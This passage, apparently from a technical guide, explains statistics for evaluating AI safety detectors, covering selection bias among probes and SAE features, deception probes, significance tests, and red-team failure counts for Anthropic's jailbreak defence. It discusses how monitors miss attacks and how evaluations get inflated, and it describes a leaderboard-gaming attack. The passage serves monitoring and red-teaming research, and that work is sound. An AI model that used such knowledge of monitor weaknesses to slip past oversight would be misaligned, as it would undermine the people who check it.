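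When unsafe cases are rare, the second check should get the cases closest to the decision threshold rather than those near 0.5. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, that threshold is a probability of about 0.1%. But no choice of probability range helps much with attacks that the detector scores as harmless. The attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average raw score of 0.01, and a system that checks the most uncertain cases first reaches such attacks last.

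## Picking the best of many probes, layers or features

The metrics so far apply to a detector that the team chose before looking at the test data, but teams usually have many candidates. A language model can have dozens of layers, and a team can train probes on each of them, in several designs and with many random seeds. The team can also search the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Each number is a feature, and researchers hope that some features match recognisable concepts such as deception. If a team tests 16,384 features on the same few cases and reports the highest AUROC, that number will be impressive even if none of the features is related to unsafe behaviour.

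### How the best score gets inflated

A measured AUROC is the true AUROC plus noise from the particular cases in the test set. For a single candidate, the noise is about as likely to raise the result as to lower it. But when many candidates are compared, the one with the highest score probably ranks first partly because noise raised its score, so that score tends to overstate its true AUROC. This overstatement is called selection bias.

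Suppose a team trains 50 probes that all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and tests them on 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. If the scores are normally distributed, each measured AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the noise is also independent between probes, the best of the 50 will score about 0.91 on average, but on new data it will average 0.80 like the others.

The bias is easiest to calculate for features that carry no information. With n₁ positives, n₀ negatives and no tied scores, the AUROC of such a feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

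√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)).

The best of N independent features then has an average AUROC of about 0.5 plus z times this standard deviation, where z is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of z is 1.5 for ten features, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.0 for 16,384.

| Uninformative features tested | Best AUROC, 20 positives and 20 negatives | Best AUROC, 20 positives and 2,000 negatives | Best AUROC, 200 positives and 200 negatives |
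|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 16,384 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The normal approximation overstates the largest of these values by 0.01 or 0.02. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Doubling the number of features from 16,384 would add less than 0.02 to the bias, even with 20 cases per class.

The number of positives matters much more, and extra negatives can't make up for a shortage of them. As the number of negatives, n₀, grows, the standard deviation approaches 1/√(12n₁), which is 0.0645 for 20 positives. With 2,000 negatives it is already 0.0649, so a million more would hardly change the chance maximum of 0.76. To keep the best of 16,384 uninformative features below 0.60, a team needs at least 130 positives, however many negatives it has.

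Picking the best of many features inflates recall at a low FPR just as easily. At an FPR of 1%, an uninformative feature catches 1% of positives on average. But with 20 positives, the best of 16,384 such features will usually catch three or four, for a recall of 15% or 20%.

### Correlated and mostly-zero features

Real candidates are rarely independent. Probes on neighbouring layers are trained on similar activations, and probes that differ only in their random seed tend to make the same mistakes. If the noise in every pair of candidates has correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In the example with 50 probes, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it from 0.11 to about 0.035.

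SAE features also break the assumption that there are no ties, because a feature is zero on most inputs. These ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose each of the 16,384 features is active on a random 5% of both safe and unsafe inputs. With 20 cases per class, the best AUROC would typically be about 0.65 instead of 0.87.

Sparsity doesn't prevent misleading scores on other metrics, though. In the same example, about 440 of the features would be active on at least three unsafe cases and no safe ones. Each would have 100% precision on the test set, and a researcher who read its top examples would see only unsafe text. Adding safe cases helps, because a feature active on 5% of inputs would almost certainly be active on at least one of 2,000 safe cases.

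### Keeping the search away from the final measurement

The simplest safeguard is to use a validation set for every choice, including the layer, features, probe design, seed and threshold, and then run the winner once on a test set. An uninformative feature that scored 0.87 on the validation set will then score about 0.50 on the test set. If the team dislikes the result, changes the design and tests again, the test set becomes a second validation set. Testing several finalists and reporting the best also biases the reported score upward. With 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the best of five uninformative finalists would average 0.58.

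Splitting the data leaves fewer positives for each purpose, which is painful when there are only 40 to begin with. Nested cross-validation uses every case for both purposes, but never at the same time:

1. Divide the cases into, say, five folds, with positives in each, and keep near-duplicates in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside and run the whole search on the other four, using a second round of cross-validation within them to compare candidates.
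3. Calculate the winner's AUROC on the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat this for each fold and average the five results.
5. Run the same search once on all the data to get the detector for actual use.

Each round may pick a different feature, so the average describes how well the search works. Feature selection has to happen inside step 2. A common mistake is to pick the features on all the data and cross-validate only the classifier built on them. If a team picks the best of 16,384 uninformative features on all 40 cases and then calculates that feature's AUROC fold by fold, the average will be about 0.87, because the team used every held-out case to choose the feature.

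A permutation test shows whether a search has found anything at all. The team shuffles the labels at random, repeats the entire search and records the best score. After doing this B times, it calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real one) / (B + 1).

Shuffling only the labels preserves the correlations and zeros in the features, so the test accounts for them without any formula. If the data contain groups of near-duplicates, the shuffle has to keep each group together. With 16,384 independent features and 20 cases per class, the best feature would need an AUROC of about 0.9 for fewer than one shuffle in 20 to match it. A small p-value suggests that at least one candidate carries information, but it doesn't correct the winner's score, which is still too high.

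Fresh data do correct it, and they make confirmation much easier. Once the team has chosen one feature, a feature with no real signal would score an AUROC above 0.61 on 20 new positives and 2,000 new negatives only 5% of the time. During the search, chance could easily have produced a best score of 0.76. Using 20 new positives to test the winner may therefore be more useful than adding them to the search data.

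### Do SAE features make better probes?

Selection bias is a particular danger in research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because there are so many features, SAEs and settings to try. To guard against it, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 binary classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, spam and sentences with the phrase "living room". Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each prompt.

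Their SAEs had between about 16,000 and a million features. For each dataset, the researchers calculated every feature's average activation on the positive and on the negative training examples. They then trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features with the largest absolute difference between the two averages. Because they selected features using only training examples, features selected by chance could not inflate the test score. This method favours features with large activations, so it may overlook one that is reliable but weakly active.

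The "quiver of arrows" comparison measures how much SAE probes add to a practitioner's existing set of probing methods, the quiver. The practitioner tries every method in the quiver, picks the one with the highest validation AUROC and reports its test AUROC. The researchers first did this with five kinds of ordinary probe, including logistic regression and a small neural network, then repeated it with SAE probes added. The change in test AUROC is what the practitioner would gain or lose by having SAE probes available.

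With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested harder conditions that they thought might favour SAEs. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this made the validation data unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again did no better.

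The quiver is slightly biased against the last method added, because each additional method is another chance for a lucky validation score to beat a better method. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain a small drop in test AUROC. But SAE probes also did worse on average than logistic regression in direct comparisons, so the selection rule isn't the reason for the negative result. The researchers also admit to a small leak, since they used test AUROC to decide which SAEs and how many features to carry forward. That doesn't explain the negative result either, because it should have helped the SAE probes if it made any difference. However, they ran the main experiments on the layer where ordinary probes worked best, which could have favored those probes.

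The smallest training sets had so few examples that several methods often had a perfect validation AUROC, and AUROC could not be used to choose between them. The researchers broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, so the choice in those cases depended on the tie-breaking rule rather than the data.

A comparison can also mislead when one side gets a more thorough search than the other. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation across all the tokens of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 datasets. These SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of the datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When they let the ordinary probes use all the tokens too, the share dropped from 19.6% to 8.7%.

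These results are informative but not decisive for rare unsafe behaviour. Even at the most extreme imbalance in the study, 5% of examples were positive, which is 500 times the base rate in the running example. The researchers also measured only AUROC, which would undervalue an SAE feature like detector A, which detects one kind of attack and almost never fires on harmless text.

The safeguards against selection bias cannot detect the leaked clues described earlier. In the study, one feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. This pattern is real within the dataset, so the feature passes a test on held-out cases and a permutation test, but the pattern would disappear on texts from another source. Another feature, for "living room",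 had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. Fresh data for testing the winning candidate should therefore come from a different source where possible.

### A hundred seeds per design

Two probes with the same design and training data can differ because training starts from random numbers. For each of their Gemini probe designs, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes with different seeds, kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data and reported its error on test data.

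The published results cover ten combinations of design and scoring rule. The top seed in the validation ranking had a test error 0.8 percentage points lower on average than the middle seed, with a median gain of 0.3 points. In one case, the top seed was slightly worse. The choice of design mattered far more, since the middle seed's error ranged from 2.7% to 8.4%.

If the researchers had picked the seed with the lowest error on the test data, the average gain would have appeared to be 2.1 points. They suggest that better validation data might close some of the gap between 0.8 and 2.1. This is plausible because their validation data contained only short prompts, so they couldn't use it to tell which seeds handled long prompts well. But the lowest of 100 test errors is partly due to luck, which can't be predicted from any validation set.

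Selection also complicates comparisons between designs, because a design whose results vary widely between seeds has more to gain from a choice among 100 than a stable one does. Kramár and colleagues therefore compared designs as best-of-100 procedures. They repeatedly resampled the seeds of both designs, picked each design's best seed on validation data, and recorded which had the lower test error. The rolling attention probe beat both linear baselines in every resample and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat a design from an automated search 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

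An ordinary bootstrap works poorly for this kind of choice. When 100 seeds are drawn with replacement, the original winner appears about 63% of the time and wins whenever it appears. For their error bars, the researchers smoothed the distribution of results before drawing from it. Their bootstrap varies only the seeds, not the test cases, so a frequency of 99.6% is not the probability that the rolling attention probe would do better on a new set of attacks.

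The automated search chose from far more candidates, about 2,500 probe designs. It used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best-scoring versions of a program. The researchers believe that a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to suit the metric. Scoring each design with several seeds reduced this noise. The final designs improved less on test data than on validation data.

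The search also had access to some long prompts that the other probes were given only in the final test, which may have helped its designs in that test. To check the designs further, the researchers tried them on public datasets with a different model. The final design did well there, with a median AUROC of 0.983, but the attention probe the search started from did equally well.

### Knockoffs for SAE features

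Sometimes the goal is a list of all the features related to a behaviour, instead of a single winner. Knockoffs are a statistical method for making such a list while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries on it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 labelled sentences. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and then followed these steps:

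1. For each feature, generate a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but is created without looking at the labels.
2. Fit one logistic regression to all 512 features and their 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients towards zero.
3. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
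4. Select every feature with W ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest value that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ) / (number of features with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1.

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, the regression is as likely to favor its knockoff as the feature itself, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. Counting the features with W below −τ therefore gives an estimate of how many such useless features have W above τ. With τ at 0.158, the method selected 129 features, of which at most about 13 should be false discoveries.

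Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features encode sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. But the method limits errors only among the features it selects, so it gives no guarantee about the 383 it leaves out.

The published numbers suggest that 75% is too high. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for the other 180. Useless features should be split about evenly between positive and negative values, so there can be only about 180 on each side, or 360 in total, which is 70% of the features. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every feature with a negative W is useless. A feature with a weak but real connection to sentiment can easily have a W near or below zero, and more data might reveal the connection.

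Redundancy makes the 75% even harder to interpret. Suppose two features were exact copies of each other and both identified negative reviews perfectly. Neither would add anything to the other, so both would be useless by the method's definition, even though either would be an excellent detector on its own. SAE features that respond to similar words have a milder version of this problem. Strong correlations between features also force each knockoff to closely resemble its original, so the regression has more trouble telling them apart.

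As further evidence, Enkhbayar cites a large gap between the average W of the selected and rejected features, 1.79 standard deviations. But the features were selected by their W, so a gap is inevitable. If we took 512 random numbers from a normal distribution and split off the highest quarter, the same calculation would give about 2.7. Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative W as actively misleading, but W is designed so that useless features get a negative value about half the time.

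Even the 10% limit on false discoveries is only approximate here. It holds exactly if the knockoffs come from the true distribution of the features, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which fits SAE features poorly because they are never negative and often exactly zero.

Keeping only the 512 most active features may be a bigger limitation for rare unsafe behaviour. A feature that fires only on requests for help with a weapon would have a tiny average activation, so it would never reach the first step. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter could miss rare but important features. To keep them, a team could filter on data with a larger share of unsafe cases, as long as it didn't reuse those cases for the selection itself.

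### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was common at the time found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the photographs. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of AI models has the same problem and a deeper one. Its equivalent of the salmon is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Earlier studies had found that probes, SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible findings on such networks. The paper adds a demonstration with BERT, an older language model. The researchers randomised BERT's weights, then looked for correlations between its activations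 and the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Many individual correlations were significant at the usual 5% level.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations. It doesn't remove the paper's other finding, that a probe trained on the random network predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation. That result wasn't a statistical fluke, because a review's words carry information about its sentiment and some of that information survives even random processing. But it doesn't show that the network itself computed the sentiment.

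Comparing the probe with probes on random networks, instead of with guessing, avoids this mistake. The researchers randomised BERT's weights 100 times, trained the same kind of probe each time and calculated a p-value with the permutation test formula, using random networks in place of shuffled labels. Probes on every layer of the real BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the probes on random networks, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction. As with the features that the knockoff method left out, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none.

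Other tasks gave more positive results. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks. Other probes used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The model's word embeddings, which are its input representations, already explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

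These tests treat each layer separately. A team that searches all the layers and reports the best one should also search all the layers of every random network, then compare the reported layer with the best layer from each random network.

Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sees as the deeper problem. Neither correction nor random networks can resolve it. The paper's example is a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output is still correct when B is switched off, so A alone seems to explain the behaviour, but switching off A makes B seem to explain it just as well. More data of the same kind can't decide between the two explanations, but a different experiment can. For example, forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output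 to 1, which an explanation based only on B can't account for. Doing the same to B rules out an explanation based only on A.

How much this matters for a safety classifier depends on what the team claims about it. A probe that flags requests for malware is useful even if it would work nearly as well on a random network, because it only needs to recognise the request, though a simple text classifier might then do just as well. A probe meant to reveal whether a model intends to deceive has to detect something the model computes. If it worked equally well on a random network, it would be relying on clues in the text, and it could miss deception when the text contained none.

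## Comparing detectors across many tests

Suppose a new detector catches 180 of 200 test positives and the current one catches 170. The 95% intervals for their recalls, 85% to 94% and 79% to 90%, overlap. A test that treats the results as two separate samples gives a p-value of 0.13, meaning two equally good detectors would differ at least this much 13% of the time. Because both detectors scored the same 200 cases, a paired test, which compares them case by case, is usually more sensitive.

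### McNemar's test at fixed thresholds

McNemar's test uses only the positives that exactly one of the two detectors catches. If the detectors have equal recall, each of these positives is equally likely to be caught by the new detector or the old one. The p-value is the probability, assuming equal recall, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. It is commonly calculated in three ways: the asymptotic version uses a normal approximation, the exact version uses the binomial distribution, and the mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split.

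| Only the new detector catches | Only the old detector catches | Asymptotic p | Mid-p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

The first two rows both fit the example of 180 against 170. A lead of ten is good evidence of a real difference if the detectors disagree on 18 positives, but poor evidence if they disagree on 50.

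The third row comes from a medical study of 21 children, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) use in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* to show how much the versions of the test can differ. They calculated false positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses many real differences. The asymptotic test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, and the test was almost as sensitive as the asymptotic test, so it's a sensible default.

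No version of the test helps much when there are few positives. In the last row, the new detector might have caught 18 of 20 positives and the old one 14, with no positive that only the old one caught. The detectors would then disagree on four positives, and neither the exact nor the mid-p test would be significant at 5%. Even if every disagreement favors the same detector, the mid-p test needs at least five disagreements to reach significance, and the exact test needs six.

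The team should run the test separately on positives, to compare recall, and on negatives, to compare FPRs. Running it on all cases together compares accuracy, which is a poor metric when positives are rare. A detector with higher recall may just have a lower threshold, so the recall comparison means little without the FPR comparison. The FPR comparison often has little statistical power too. For example, if the old detector flags nine of 3,000 negatives and the new one flags three, two of which the old one didn't flag, the mid-p value is 0.07.

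### DeLong's test for AUROC

DeLong's test compares two AUROCs without needing a threshold. For each positive, it calculates the share of negatives that score lower, and for each negative, the share of positives that score higher. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC, and their spread gives its standard error:

SE² = (variance of the positives' shares) / n₁ + (variance of the negatives' shares) / n₀,

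where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. For the list of ten cases used earlier to draw the curves, the AUROC of 0.79 has a standard error of 0.16. To compare two detectors, the test subtracts one detector's share from the other's for each case and applies the same formula to the differences. The AUROC difference divided by its standard error is then compared with a normal distribution.

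With 20 positives, the first variance is a rough estimate, and the normal approximation is poor when AUROC is close to 1. If both detectors rank every positive above every negative, the estimated standard error is zero. DeLong's test can also miss differences that matter, because it compares only AUROC. Detectors A and B from the section on ranking have the same AUROC, but A catches far more positives at a low FPR.

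According to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, DeLong's test requires fixed, already trained models and a random test sample that is independent of the training data. Oversampling some kinds of cases makes the sample non-random. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* simulated studies that chose whom to measure partly by a trait related to the markers. The AUROCs of two equally good markers could then be biased by different amounts, and DeLong's test found false differences too often. A team that labels mainly the cases its old detector scored highly could have the same problem unless it reweights them as described earlier.

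Cross-validation breaks the other requirement, because each case that tests one model helps to train the others. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of models with the same expected performance in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*. DeLong's test on ten-fold cross-validation results found a difference at the 5% level in 21% of runs, and in 77% when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times. Repeating cross-validation makes the average more stable, but the test treats every repetition as new data.

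An ordinary t-test on the results from the ten folds also fails, with a false positive rate of about 19% on average. If the results of any two folds have correlation ρ, their spread underestimates the true variance by a factor of 1 − ρ, and ρ can't be estimated from one round of cross-validation. Of the 210 biomedical studies whose tests Zeng and colleagues could check, 97% ignored this correlation. A team with too few positives for a separate test set should therefore not run these tests on its cross-validation results.

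### A paired bootstrap for recall at a fixed FPR

Neither test compares recall at a fixed FPR when the threshold comes from the test negatives. A bootstrap can do this by simulating new test sets:

1. Group related cases into clusters, for example all prompts built from one attack template or all exchanges from one user.
2. Draw clusters with replacement, separately for positives and negatives, and keep both detectors' scores for every case drawn.
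3. Reset each detector's threshold so that it flags the chosen share of the resampled negatives.
4. Calculate both recalls on the resampled positives and record the difference.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Drawing whole clusters accounts for near-duplicates. Keeping the original thresholds in step 3 would leave out the uncertainty in the thresholds. But if the team set its thresholds on separate validation data, it should keep them fixed and compare both recall and FPR.

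Bootstrap intervals can be much too narrow when there are few positives. In the example with 20 positives, four of which only the new detector catches, the bootstrap interval for the gain in recall runs from 5 to 40 percentage points, even with fixed thresholds. It excludes zero because only about 1% of resamples leave out all four of those positives, yet McNemar's exact p-value is 0.125. If both detectors catch every positive in the original sample and in every resample, the interval has zero width.

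Having few negatives is also a problem. At an FPR of 0.1% with 1,000 negatives, the threshold depends on the two or three highest negative scores. No bootstrap resample can contain a negative score above the original maximum, and about 37% of resamples omit the highest-scoring negative.

### How comparisons multiply

A team that compares two detectors on five datasets, four kinds of harm, three metrics and two thresholds runs 120 tests. If the detectors were equally good, about six of these tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Adding detectors increases the number of tests even faster, because each pair can be compared. For example, the 18 guard models in *TRACE* form 153 pairs.

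The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false discovery in a set of tests. For m independent tests at level α with no real differences, it is 1 − (1 − α)^m, or 64% for 20 tests at 5%. The same formula gives the chance that a monitor raises at least one false alarm over m independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of α.

Three common corrections lower the limit that a p-value has to meet. The Bonferroni correction divides α by m, the number of tests. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same order but compares the p-value at rank k with kα/m. It counts the last result that meets its limit, and every result ranked before it, as significant.

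The table applies them to ten p-values at a level of 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
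| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Accepted** | **6 without correction** | **2** | **2** | **5** |

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. At least as many results pass under Holm as under Bonferroni, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is simplicity. The two methods agree here, but if the third p-value were 0.006, that result would pass only under Holm.

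Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false. The 5% applies to the average over many sets of tests, so it doesn't mean that each of the five accepted results has a 5% chance of being false. If the third p-value were 0.017, it would exceed its own limit, but the procedure would still accept it because the fifth is within its limit. The procedure can also be sensitive to small changes. If the fifth p-value were 0.026 instead of 0.024, only four results would pass.

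### Which correction to use

The family-wise error rate is the right one to control when a single false discovery would make the conclusion wrong. For example, a team might claim that a new detector beats the old one on cyber misuse after testing ten kinds of harm, when it would have announced a win on any of them. The false discovery rate suits a screen whose hits the team will test again, such as a search for SAE features related to deception. A few false hits then only add some extra testing, while a Bonferroni correction might discard most of the real ones.

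Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, ran such a screen on automatically rewritten prompts. They tested 60 combinations of prompt feature and task type. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about three, but only two remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Gong and Wen call those two confirmatory and treat the rest as hypotheses for later work. Separating the results this way is good practice, but "confirmatory" is too strong for results that nobody has yet tested on new data. One of the two changed sign when they left out one dataset.

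Which tests the team groups together can change the result. Suppose the team adds ten comparisons with a trivial baseline to the ten in the table, and all the added comparisons have tiny p-values. The result with a p-value of 0.04 now ranks 16th of 20. Its Benjamini–Hochberg limit rises from 0.03 to 0.04, so it passes without any new evidence in its favour.

Shuffling and resampling tests need many repetitions for their p-values to stay significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The smallest possible p-value from B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests at the 0.05 level requires at least 1,199 shuffles.

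#### Dependent tests

Tests of the same two detectors on the same cases are usually correlated, since a detector with higher recall at an FPR of 0.1% will probably have higher recall at 1% too. Bonferroni and Holm work under any dependence between tests, but they can be much stricter than necessary. If 20 tests at the 5% level always gave the same result, the chance of a false discovery would be 5% without any correction.

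The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under some kinds of positive dependence. A version that works under any dependence divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 2.9 for ten tests. It would accept only one of the ten results, fewer than Bonferroni would.

A permutation test can account for dependence between the tests. The team randomly swaps the two detectors' flags within each cluster, reruns all the tests and records the smallest p-value, repeating this many times. A result from the original data counts as significant if fewer than 5% of the swapped datasets have a smallest p-value at or below its own.

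#### Overstated effects

Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce the number of false discoveries but don't make the remaining estimates accurate. Suppose a new detector's true gain in recall is 5 percentage points and the standard error of the measured gain is 4 points. The measured gain must be at least 7.8 points to be significant at the 5% level, so every significant gain is an overestimate. These significant gains average 10 points, twice the true value.

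A stricter limit makes the overstatement worse. With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, a measured gain must be at least 11.2 points to pass, and the gains that pass average 13. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,551 medical trials, which estimated that typical significant results exaggerate the effect and that their 95% intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time. Measuring the gain again on fresh cases gives an unbiased estimate, as long as the team reports it whatever the result.

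### Thirteen failures against two

The tests described so far need a reasonable number of errors to compare, but a good safety system very rarely has serious failures. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the older design of Anthropic's jailbreak defence, and 2 in 226,000 queries to its first successor. That is 0.019 and 0.009 failures per thousand queries, so the older design failed about twice as often.

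A conditional exact test takes the total of 15 failures as given. The successor received 24.5% of all the queries, so if the two designs were equally robust, each failure would have a 24.5% chance of being one of the successor's. The probability that two or fewer of the 15 would be is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

A gap this large in the successor's favour would therefore appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the older design's failure rate to the successor's runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the older design could be twice as robust or far less robust. If the measured rates were exactly right, a study would need roughly 1.7 million queries to each design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a one-sided 5% level.

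Even these figures are optimistic, because the test treats queries as independent. A red-teamer may send thousands of queries while developing one attack, and someone who finds one weakness is more likely to find another. It would be better to use the red-teamer as the unit of analysis, but the published totals don't break down failures by red-teamer.

Effort also differed in ways the number of queries doesn't measure. If serious failures tend to appear only after long work on the same system, a design that received a third of the queries would show fewer than a third of the failures even if it was no more robust. The two designs also guarded different Claude models, which the researchers think made little difference.

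A second successor had 5 failures in 569,000 queries, and the final system had 1 in 198,000. The final system's failure rate is lower than the pooled rate of the two successors, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. The published rates are therefore weak evidence for ranking any of these designs, although the small number of failures in each is informative.

### Choosing the comparison after seeing the results

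Even with the same counts, the result depends heavily on which comparison an analyst picks. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 failures in 993,000 queries and lowers the one-sided p-value against the older design from 0.25 to 0.045. If we count only the attacks that answered every target question, the older design has four and its first successor has one, and the ratio of their rates falls from 2.1 to 1.3. Either choice could be reasonable if made in advance. An analyst who makes it after seeing the counts can choose the conclusion, even if each analysis is correct and the analyst runs only one.

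Choosing a metric after seeing the results is harder to correct for than running many tests. In the section on costs, balanced accuracy ranked detector D above detector E, while F1 at the real base rate ranked E above D. Both differences are real, so with enough data both would be significant after any correction. A team that calculates every metric and reports the favourable one can therefore claim that either detector is better. The only way to prevent this is to choose the metric for how well it fits the decision.

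Choosing when to stop a test based on its results also inflates false discoveries. For example, a team might run two detectors side by side on live traffic and check the p-value every day until it falls below 0.05. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, checking 100 times this way produced a significant result for a nonexistent effect in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a method designed for repeated checks.

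### Using one test set many times

Researchers often measure a detector on a test set, change the design and measure it again. Each result influences the next design, so they can't list all their tests in advance and correct for them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy. Its experiment used 20,000 cases, split evenly into a training set and a holdout set. Each case had 10,000 random variables and a randomly assigned label, so the data contained no signal. A simulated analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded 0.01 in size in each. The 500 of these with the strongest training correlations then voted on the label. This classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set but only 50% accurate on fresh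 data.

The analyst overfit the holdout set despite using it only to confirm single variables, which looks like good practice. Each confirmed variable has a holdout correlation of about 0.015 by chance, which is too small to matter alone. Together, 500 such correlations that all favour the right answer shift the total vote by about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough for 63% accuracy on that set.

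To address this problem, the researchers proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls access to the holdout set. When the analyst asks for a result, the algorithm compares the training and holdout values. If they are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout cases. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised limit, it returns the holdout value with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

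The proven guarantee needs far more data than a safety team has. Under the theorem's constants, answering 100 questions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires over five million holdout cases, even with a budget of one. The researchers used much looser settings in their experiment and say the theoretical values aren't meant for direct use. But noise large enough to hide individual cases would also hide most differences in recall on 200 positives. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a related scheme that releases less information, only whether a hypothesis passed.

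*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. A submission gets a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. The paper shows why this is needed by describing an attack on an ordinary leaderboard. A competitor submits random answers, keeps the sets that score better than chance and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 61%, although they are no better than guessing. Under the Ladder rule, this advantage grows far more slowly with the number of submissions.

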